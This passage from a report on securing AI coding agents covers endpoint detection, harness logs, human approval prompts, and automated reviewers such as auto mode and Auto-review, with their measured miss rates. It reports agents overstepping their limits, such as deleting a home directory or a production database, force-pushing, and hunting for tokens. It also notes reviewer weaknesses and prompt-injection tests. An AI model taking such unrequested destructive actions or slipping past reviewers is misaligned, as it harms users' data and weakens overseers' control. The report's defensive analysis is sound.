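A security team can therefore relax its detection rules for downloads and odd-looking PowerShell commands, where most agent activity is harmless, and keep those for stored passwords, public tunnels and programs that start at login.

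### Adding the harness's own logs

Even with better exemptions, endpoint records don't show what the user wanted, which was the problem Elastic had. The harness has that information. Codex, for example, can export logs of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and connections that its network proxy allowed or refused.

OpenAI uses these logs to investigate EDR alerts about its own staff's agents. When the endpoint software reports unusual behaviour by Codex, a separate AI agent reads the original request and the Codex logs around the event, then passes its analysis to the security team. The aim is to distinguish between expected behaviour, benign mistakes and activity that needs escalation. The category for mistakes is useful because an agent's mistake is neither an attack nor a false alarm. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the analysis is right.

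In the Elastic case, the harmless explanation for the tunnel would be much more likely if the developer had asked for remote access to the dashboard. If the developer had asked only for a change to the dashboard's layout, the tunnel would look like an overeager action or the work of a hijacked agent.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system of this kind, built by Uber. The software reads the local logs of the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Cline, and reconstructs each session from the user's prompt to the final result. It runs on more than 7,200 machines and processes over 10,000 sessions a day. One model screens every session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones using company policies, known attack methods and the source code of the agent's tools.

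Of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts, 34% were real problems, most often exposed credentials. Another 17% were correct detections with no malicious intent, mainly from staff who test Uber's security. The remaining 49% were false alarms, many of them caused by long sessions on large codebases. That many false alarms still make a lot of work for analysts, but 51% accuracy is far better than the 5% in the hypothetical example.

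In a test of 302 tasks, the system raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless ones and caught 28 of 42 attacks, a miss rate of 33%. Without the first screening model, the miss rate fell to about 20%, but the system raised two false alarms and cost 29% more to run. The test covered attacks and breaches of company policy, so it doesn't show how well the system recognises honest mistakes.

Harness logs are often ordinary files in the developer's account, where an agent's commands may be able to change or delete them. Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, argues for recording events in the operating system's kernel, out of the agent's reach. The agent's written reasoning in these logs can also mislead, as it did in the Mythos 5 incident. A security team needs the kernel's record to establish what the agent did and the harness's record to find out what the user asked for.

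Prompts can also contain private or confidential material. Uber keeps its records for 13 months, lets only security staff see them, and removes passwords where it can.

Where an agent runs affects how easily a team can attribute its actions. Fishbein recommends a container or virtual machine, partly because it separates the agent's activity from the developer's. But Canale and Soulis's detector missed agents running in WSL 2, the Linux system inside Windows, because those processes were not visible from the host. A company that moves its agents into virtual machines therefore has to collect records from inside them as well.

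### What EDR records of an ordinary deletion

When Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac in December 2025, an EDR product would probably have recorded Claude Code starting a shell that ran `rm` on four folders. None of this looks like an attack, because the command did not read passwords, open a connection or install anything that would run later.

None of the cases that Sophos, Elastic and Fishbein describe involves a mistaken deletion, so they don't show whether EDR would catch one. A product might treat the sudden loss of thousands of files as ransomware or sabotage. But build tools and package managers also delete thousands of files at a time, so a rule sensitive enough to catch a lost project folder would probably fire during normal work too.

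Deletions can also be behavioural twins. The endpoint record is the same whether a developer asked an agent to delete an old folder or the agent picked that folder by mistake. No amount of extra detail about the deletion would show whether the developer wanted it. Li and colleagues similarly point out that EDR software records a file write but not the prompt behind it.

A company can write its own rules for deletions that are almost never intended. If the EDR software records programs' arguments, a rule could flag any `rm` command that names the home directory. Like the similar Santa rule described earlier, it would miss a deletion done from a Python script.

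The record is more useful after a deletion. It can show when the deletion happened, which agent session to look at, and which folders the command named. The developer then knows what to restore, but can't recover the files' contents from the record.

### Whether an alert can arrive in time

A blocking rule can stop an action before it takes effect, as Sophos's rules did with the downloads. An ordinary alert only starts an investigation, which is too slow to stop a deletion. The agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to delete the production database. In the September junction case, Claude Code removed about 55,500 files in under two minutes, or at least 460 a second on average. At that rate, about 4,600 files would have been gone before software that needed ten seconds to recognise the problem could respond, and an analyst who opened the alert five minutes later would have been too late to save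 any.

Uber's software collects agents' logs once an hour. Li and colleagues found that an exposed credential had often left the company by the time the software reported it. The owner could still replace the credential, but there were soon too many of these alerts for people to review.

Alerts are more useful when harm builds up slowly. Lagonsin (2026), in *Excellent for Mac spots AI coding agent risks on Macs*, reports that agents on the Mac of Matt Waite, a software company's founder, sent his email address in more than 150 web requests over about two weeks before he found out by chance. He traced the leak to 58 commands by Claude Code's sub-agents. An alert on the first day could have prevented most of the requests. Waite's company has since released a free app that searches agents' logs for such problems. Similarly, closing Elastic's tunnel even a day late would have ended the exposure.

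To act sooner, Uber added checks through hooks in Claude Code and Cursor. A script scans each prompt for text that looks like a password or key and can block the prompt before it reaches the agent. It flagged 212 different credentials, of which 206 were real. This works well because many keys have a recognisable format.

Security companies have started to use hooks too, which provide the prompts and planned tool calls that EDR lacks. *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026) quotes SentinelOne's product chief as claiming that traditional EDR can't see agents because they sit inside other platforms. That is overstated, since Sophos and Elastic could both see what agents' processes did.

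A preview feature in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product, uses hooks in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI to check the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. A company can block threats or only record them, and Microsoft recommends recording first to see how accurate the detections are. CrowdStrike has also extended its AI detection product to Claude Code.

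Microsoft's feature runs early enough to stop a deletion, but it checks for prompt injection. An agent that has confused two folders has usually read no hidden instructions, so the check finds nothing. To catch this mistake, a hook would have to compare the planned command with what the developer asked for.

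## Approval by people and by automated reviewers

The developer can compare a planned command with the original request at an approval prompt, or an automated reviewer can do it instead.

In a large test by Anthropic, people did badly at reviewing coding agents' actions, and an automated reviewer did much better. But automated reviewers still let through too many dangerous actions to be the only protection for files that a developer can't replace.

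### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study measured how they answered prompts.

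Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, evaluated the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the figures for two of the four combinations below. The other two can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Having a person also check auto mode's decisions would have added very little, because the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands it allowed.

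The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the main problem, though, because even fresh testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain part of the drop.

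Anthropic sells auto mode and published these results in the announcement that made it the default, so the study deserves some suspicion. Anthropic recorded the testers' answers, but the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. If those commands resembled the examples in auto mode's own rules, the test favoured auto mode.

The testers also weren't working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose. A developer who sees their own home directory in a deletion command has more reason to stop. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the substituted command may have been easier to notice than a real overeager action, which normally has some connection to the task. The true figure for developers could therefore be well above or below 13.6%, but only a very large error would close a gap of 75 percentage points.

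People can do better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people with no professional software background to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Their prompts described consequences in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and answering them was their only task, whereas a developer gets a line of shell code in the middle of other work. Because the actions also differed so much, comparing the two results can't show how much each of these conditions matters.

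### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. One interviewee described an agent that had asked to delete the whole C: drive.

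Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem much less likely than others to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

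Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. Emailing everyone a warning after an incident therefore probably won't help much.

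### Approval rates and rejected plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, another sign of inattention. By comparison, they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

The 97% is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and Trębacz and colleagues count that as a success.

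The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because a user who rejects a plan often wants a different design and may see no danger in the first one. Claude Code labels the option for rejecting a plan "No, keep planning". Still, users couldn't disagree with 39% of plans without reading them. People seem to pay attention when asked about decisions they care about, which is a reason to ask them about fewer, larger decisions.

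### Serious harm in real sessions

The tester experiment measured single answers, so Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

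Harm at least that severe, and not explicitly requested by the user, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so the gap could come from how sessions were flagged. Suppose that 20 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, and that the safety systems flagged all of them along with 297 harmless manual sessions and 813 harmless auto mode sessions. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though neither mode was safer. These counts are invented because Anthropic doesn't give the real ones. Auto mode sessions can run longer without a pause, which might well set off more false flags.

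Users also chose their own mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Some commands in manual mode could have run without a prompt because a broad command rule allowed them. The comparison is therefore consistent with the experiment's result but adds little evidence for it.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode reviews only some actions. Claude Code first applies the user's command rules, ignoring the broadest ones. It then allows most read-only actions and edits to workspace files. The reviewer checks most of the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to sub-agents. By default, the reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's documentation.

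The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's explanations, as described earlier. It also removes tool output, because an attacker's planted instructions would appear there.

Without tool output, if an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. But when Anthropic included the output and the agent's messages, the reviewer got worse at recognising overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well as the output and the agent's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

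The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass at this point. If the first stage blocks an action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic's tests from March 2026 show what the second stage gains and loses:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, of 10,000 from staff's real work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
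| Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40, but it more than doubled the share of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a reviewer that blocked one harmless action in twelve would be hard to use.

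After repeated denials, manual prompts return, and auto mode resumes if the user approves the blocked action. A person then makes the final decision on actions that the reviewer blocked as dangerous. In one group of Yan's study, a model passed all seven unauthorised actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

During an unattended run, nobody is available to approve actions. In March, Claude Code ended such a run after repeated denials, but Anthropic now has it refuse the action and continue working. If the automated reviewer fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

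### How Auto-review differs

Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so a command that can run inside the sandbox runs without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide describes it as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 reached the reviewer.

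| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Most shell commands and web requests, whether or not a sandbox is on | Requests to exceed the sandbox's limits, and some tool calls that need approval |
| Reads tool output | No | Yes, in shortened form |
| Reads the agent's messages | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Can look things up | No, but Claude Code supplies some facts | Yes, with read-only checks |
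| Stops the agent after | 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The difference matters most for work in progress. Suppose Ana, the developer in the earlier examples, has a morning's uncommitted edits in her `shop` project, and the agent runs `rm -rf` on the folder that holds them. In Codex, the sandbox allows the deletion because the folder is in the workspace, so Auto-review doesn't check it. Claude Code first runs `git status`, then sends the reviewer the command along with the information that the project contains uncommitted work.

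Codex better protects files outside the workspace. Its sandbox blocks a mistaken deletion of Ana's documents unless the agent requests to leave the sandbox and the reviewer approves. Claude Code users can get similar protection by turning on its sandbox along with auto mode.

Auto-review considers both how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorised it. OpenAI says Auto-review can approve even a high-risk action if the authorisation is strong enough. If it refuses, the agent must not try to reach the same result another way. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but Auto-review checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

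Auto-review blocked 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behaviour, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. In a separate set of prompt-injection cases, it blocked 99.3% of attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. That fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer mostly let those cases through because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

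### Why auto mode missed overeager actions

Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions is the most realistic of these tests, because agents had attempted all of the actions in real sessions. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the reviewer took this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic called a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use full-access mode, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. Its August experiment suggests that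 few people check that carefully.

Auto mode has changed a lot since March, when the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model. Anthropic's current rules are also much stricter about consent. Telling Claude "you can force-push" no longer clears the block, because the user has to name the branch. An approval normally covers one action unless the user says it covers more.

Several other rules match incidents described earlier. By default, the reviewer now blocks public tunnels to a service on the laptop, deletion of temporary files by age or wildcard, and `rm -rf` on a variable if the conversation doesn't show what the variable contains. The last rule might not have stopped the GPT-5.6 deletions. The model had tried to set `$HOME` itself, so a reviewer that treated the assignment as successful would have made the same mistake.

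Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested some of the changes by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. The August announcement didn't include a repeat of the March test on real overeager actions, so it doesn't show how much the 17% miss rate from that test has improved.

### When nobody has told the reviewer the limits

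An independent test from November 2026 found far higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave each of three coding agents 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files and branches. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code.

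The requests were deliberately ambiguous. One asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. The test's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's earlier tool output. A careful person with the same information would have missed many of these actions too.

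The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as deleting only files owned by a particular user, and resubmitted the same actions. Both kinds of error fell sharply:

| Reviewer | Missed before | Missed after | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

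The "before" figures differ slightly from the first results because they come from a repeat of the original test. A stronger reviewer model brought no such gain. The agents also behaved better when they knew the limits. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

Yang and colleagues took the extra sentences from the answer key, so these were always complete and correct, but a developer in a hurry will leave something out. A sentence about which files or jobs belong to the task still takes little effort to write, and it helps the agent before the reviewer has to act.

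Some errors remained because of the reviewers' design. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, and the job's owner appears in tool output that Claude Code's reviewer doesn't read. In a test procedure based on Qwen Code's reviewer, the miss rate on such cancellations was 60% without tool output and 4% with it, even though the limits were explicit in both cases. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, nearly always because the damage looked small or reversible.

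### Why the miss rates aren't comparable

The published results range from 7% to 93%, and most of that range comes from how each group chose its dangerous actions.

| Reviewer and source | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues, April | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic, August | 1,053 substituted prompts | 11% |
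| Auto mode, Anthropic, August | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |
| Three reviewers, Yang and colleagues, November | 143 actions on ambiguous tasks | 54–93% |

Auto-review's 9.7% and auto mode's 17% aren't directly comparable. Anthropic collected real actions, including some that nobody noticed at the time, while OpenAI generated examples, which may be more clear-cut. The two reviewers also face different actions in practice, because Codex's sandbox handles most actions before they reach Auto-review. Yang and colleagues had to configure Codex to review commands inside the sandbox, so their 93% doesn't describe how Codex normally works.

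Comparing whole products can also mislead. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attacks, and none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without a reviewer, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and only 0.09% against recent Claude models. Most of the difference between the products therefore came from the models, although Auto-review did block many attacks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

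### Commands that hide what they do

A reviewer can't judge an effect it doesn't know about, however well it understands the user. A request to rebuild a project might lead the agent to run `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile determines what `clean` deletes. In most projects it deletes old build files, but with a faulty Makefile the same command could delete the source code and the Git history.

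*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a reviewer that runs a command before judging it. Caper saves the state of a container, runs the command there with the network off, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes. If not, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why the model rejected the command.

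Each of 102 test tasks contained a harmful deletion or overwrite hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Damage occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode's method and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless copies of the same tasks, so it didn't reduce damage just by refusing more. In a broader set of 682 tasks, damage occurred in 19.7% with no reviewer, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

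These tests used other companies' models as the agent and the reviewer, so the figures for auto mode don't describe the product that Anthropic runs. The weakness is still plausible, because auto mode can take account of a script that the agent wrote but doesn't receive the contents of a Makefile that the agent only read.

Caper took about 3.2 seconds to approve a typical command, roughly as long as the same model took without the report. Its main limitation is that it can't rehearse changes to remote systems. A rehearsed command to delete a cloud database would either fail because the network is off or, if the network were on, actually delete the database.

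### What a 17% miss rate means over time

Every dangerous attempt is another chance for the reviewer to make a mistake. At a 17% miss rate, it stops 83% of attempts. The chance that it stops all five of five independent attempts is 0.83⁵, or 39%, so the chance that at least one gets through is 61%.

| Assumed miss rate | At least one of 5 gets through | At least one of 20 gets through |
|---|---|---|
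| 7% | 30% | 77% |
| 11% | 44% | 90% |
| 17% | 61% | 98% |

The hypothetical team introduced at the start, which runs 250 sessions and sees one harmful action a week, would reach five attempts in five weeks. Those attempts would come from different tasks, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent. Attempts within one session are not independent, because a reviewer that has misread the user's consent once will probably misread it again, and an agent that has just been denied may give up.

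A sandbox can reduce this risk more than a better reviewer would. If four of the five attempts target files outside the workspace and the sandbox stops them, only one depends on the reviewer, and the chance of damage falls from 61% to 17%. This holds only if the reviewer can't let those commands out of the sandbox, but Auto-review exists to let commands out. Claude Code users can prevent this for most commands with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting.

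### Judgement by a model or fixed limits

People who favour fixed limits want to know in advance what an agent can't do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that checks in ordinary code offer more predictable and robust guarantees than checks by a model. A sandbox applies the same rules every time, without having to interpret the Makefile or the user's wishes, and an administrator can test it before anyone relies on it. Barring faults in the sandbox itself, it misses none of the writes it covers.

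Supporters of automated reviewers reply that a fixed rule can't take into account whether the developer asked for a particular force-push. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning that its answers can depend on the circumstances but are not guaranteed. Anthropic adds that a sandbox takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Developers also switch to full-access mode when limits get in their way too often.

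The PocketOS deletion supports the case for both reviewing agents' actions and limiting their permissions. A reviewer could have stopped the agent's search for a token even though nobody had thought to protect the file that held it. A token that could only change domains would have made the deletion impossible, whatever the agent or a reviewer believed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both intend their automated reviewers to supplement fixed limits. A user can tell Claude "don't push" and the reviewer will enforce it, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a "hard guarantee". OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox to cover their normal work before making the reviewer more lenient.

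The disagreement is therefore mostly about limits that someone could write down but usually doesn't. Yan let one group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask me" and only 16 were outright bans. The group then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions that the "ask me" rules sent back to them. They were not developers, but the result suggests that leaving each user to draw up their own limits is risky.

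A security team can set limits that apply to everyone, such as no writes outside the workspace and no production tokens on laptops. An automated reviewer is better suited to actions like force-pushing or publishing a package, where whether to allow the action depends on the request. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review what Claude does. Reviewers are more likely to notice a problem if Claude presents the whole change as a plan than if it asks about each command.

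## Why developers switch protections off, and what keeps them on

Developers turn off a sandbox or a reviewer more often because it gets in the way of their work than because they like taking risks, so a security team can do a lot to keep these protections on by making them less disruptive. Administrators can also lock the settings, but if a lock makes the work impossible, developers tend to do that work somewhere else.

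### What a protection costs the developer

Security controls can create extra work and delay for the people who have to live with them. With coding agents, the main problems are interruptions from approval prompts, broken tools, slower builds and set-up work. For example, a filtering proxy breaks database drivers that can't use it. Software that inspects every new program slows down a build that creates hundreds of them, and a container needs an image with the right tools before anyone can start.

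Permission prompts are more disruptive with an agent than with most software, because they stop the agent as well as the person. Suppose Ana, the developer in the earlier examples, starts a four-hour job before going home, and five minutes later the agent asks for permission to download a file. When she returns the next morning, the agent is still waiting for her answer and the job isn't done.

Even during the day, the time spent on approvals adds up. If Ana runs five sessions of 40 actions each, half the actions need approval, and each approval takes ten seconds (these numbers are invented), she spends about 17 minutes answering 100 prompts. She also has to find her place again in her other work.

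### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were how compliance would burden or benefit the employee, and how the employee thought it would burden or benefit the company. The compliance budget is the amount of trouble people will accept for security before they stop complying. Beautement and colleagues argue that companies should manage it like a financial budget, because it can limit how well their security measures work.

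According to Sasse's slides in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the perceived burden of security tasks matters more than the measurable burden, and it accumulates from one task to the next. The slides also distinguish several kinds of burden, which are easy to recognise in work with agents.

| Cost | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Mental effort | Working out what a long shell command will delete |
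| Delay | The agent waits for an answer while the developer is in a meeting |
| Failure | The project's tests can't reach their database from inside the sandbox |
| Restart | The developer loses the thread of other work at every prompt |

The inconvenience of security controls adds up, so one control can fail because of the others. A developer who has already put up with slow scans, expired passwords and 60 prompts may turn off the sandbox over a single failed test, even though the sandbox had caused very little trouble until then. A security team that wants to add a control may therefore do better to remove one first.

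Routine approval prompts are a good candidate for removal. They interrupt the developer every time, and in Anthropic's experience people stopped few of the dangerous commands they saw. A sandbox needs the developer's attention mostly during set-up and when it breaks something.

The budget is a way of thinking about the problem, and nobody can measure how much of it a developer has left. Seventeen interviews can't establish how many prompts a developer will tolerate, or whether two people on the same team have similar limits.

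### Workarounds before coding agents

Employees were finding ways around security controls long before coding agents existed. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees at a large multinational company. All 118 knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it, but many still broke the security rules.

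Fifty-three of them said that a security mechanism had blocked their main task, and 43 had responded with unapproved methods. One had learned to ask outside contacts to change a file's extension so that it would get through. A new team member used colleagues' logins for the roughly four months it took to get his own access. A developer who has to wait a week for a narrow cloud token is in a similar position, except that a broader token may already be on the laptop.

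Kirlappos and colleagues call these practices shadow security. Employees replaced a rule they couldn't follow with something they thought was safe enough, and sometimes they were wrong. One copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, which doesn't help if the stick gets lost on the way. Similarly, a developer might turn off an agent's sandbox and write "never delete anything outside this project" in the instructions file. The developer has thought about the risk, but the operating system no longer enforces the limit.

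Nineteen employees in the study also described security measures that took no extra effort because they came with some other part of the job. In one new office wing without fixed desks, people cleared away their papers because a colleague might sit there the next day. A sandbox that is on from the first session works in much the same way, as long as the usual tools run inside it.

These numbers show how many interviewees brought up a subject, so they don't measure how common it was. The interviewees also volunteered through a company newsletter, and people with a complaint about security may have been more eager to take part.

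### How often agents run without prompts

By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in full-access mode, according to Anthropic. Claude Code's sandbox is a separate setting that is off by default. The figure doesn't show how many of these sessions ran in a container or a virtual machine, where full access is much less dangerous.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used full-access mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. It doesn't report the two groups separately, so a developer who clicked once to allow `npm test` counts the same as one who never sees a prompt. The figure is good evidence that most users have tried to get rid of some prompts, but it doesn't show how many have got rid of all of them.

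The 25% is also a share of sessions rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. This hardly matters for a security team, since each of those sessions can reach whatever the developer's account can reach.

### Whether experienced users have earned the right to trust the agent

A more favourable reading is that developers drop the prompts once they have learned what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives this some support. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions, which is consistent with growing trust.

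Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next pause), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in if something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

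The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because 9% is nearly double 5% but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted.

There are other explanations for the pattern, some of which Anthropic raises. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise could be people discovering the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more steering. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February was an unusually heavy user, averaging about five a day. People who had a bad accident early on may have stopped using Claude Code long before reaching 750 sessions.

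Why users interrupt Claude matters more here than how often they do it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing damage isn't among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

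That kind of supervision catches a wrong design after ten minutes but is much less useful against a wrong deletion. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, and the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so many turns end before a person has understood what is happening.

Personal experience is also a poor guide to rare accidents. Suppose a developer has watched 750 sessions of 40 actions each, and none of those 30,000 actions did any harm. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, but not that it is far below. At a rate of one in 10,000, the team of 250 sessions a week described at the start would still average one harmful action a week.

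Experience can justify turning off the prompts, since the developer has learned that they are nearly always about harmless commands, but it doesn't justify turning off the sandbox, which protects against an accident that hasn't happened yet.

### Turning off the prompts and keeping the sandbox

Products don't always make it obvious that these are separate decisions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the combinations for Codex:

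| Codex setting | Who approves steps beyond the sandbox | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| `--sandbox workspace-write --ask-for-approval on-request` | The developer | On |
| The same, with Auto-review | Mostly a reviewer model | On |
| `--sandbox workspace-write --ask-for-approval never` | Nobody, so Codex has to manage without them | On |
| `--yolo` | Nobody, and no step needs approval | Off |

The last two rows both give the developer a session without prompts. If the agent runs `rm -rf ~/`, the first of them loses the contents of the workspace and the second loses the home directory. Unfortunately the dangerous option is also the shortest to type. (Its full name, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, is a better description.)

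With the `never` setting, a command that needs the network or another folder fails, and Codex does what it can without that command, so some jobs can't be finished. OpenAI also offers a middle setting that shows chosen kinds of prompt and automatically refuses the rest. A developer could use it to see only requests to leave the sandbox.

A team can save a combination of settings in a profile file, which developers select by name when they start Codex. Setting this up takes an administrator a few minutes and makes the safe way to avoid prompts almost as quick as `--yolo`.

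### How far a sandbox and a reviewer reduce the prompts

When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, it reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. With the same reduction, Ana's 100 prompts a day would fall to 16, and the 17 minutes she spends on them would fall to less than three.

Anthropic didn't say how many people the 84% figure covered or what they were working on, and its staff know the product better than most. The figure also counts only prompts. A developer whose database driver stops working is worse off despite seeing fewer of them. Teams that rely on Docker or plain `ssh` may find the sandbox more disruptive than they would expect from the figure.

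For Codex, Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. Their example of 10,000 actions, introduced earlier, shows what happened to the 720 that went beyond the sandbox:

| Stage | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Run inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Ask to go beyond it | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
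| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

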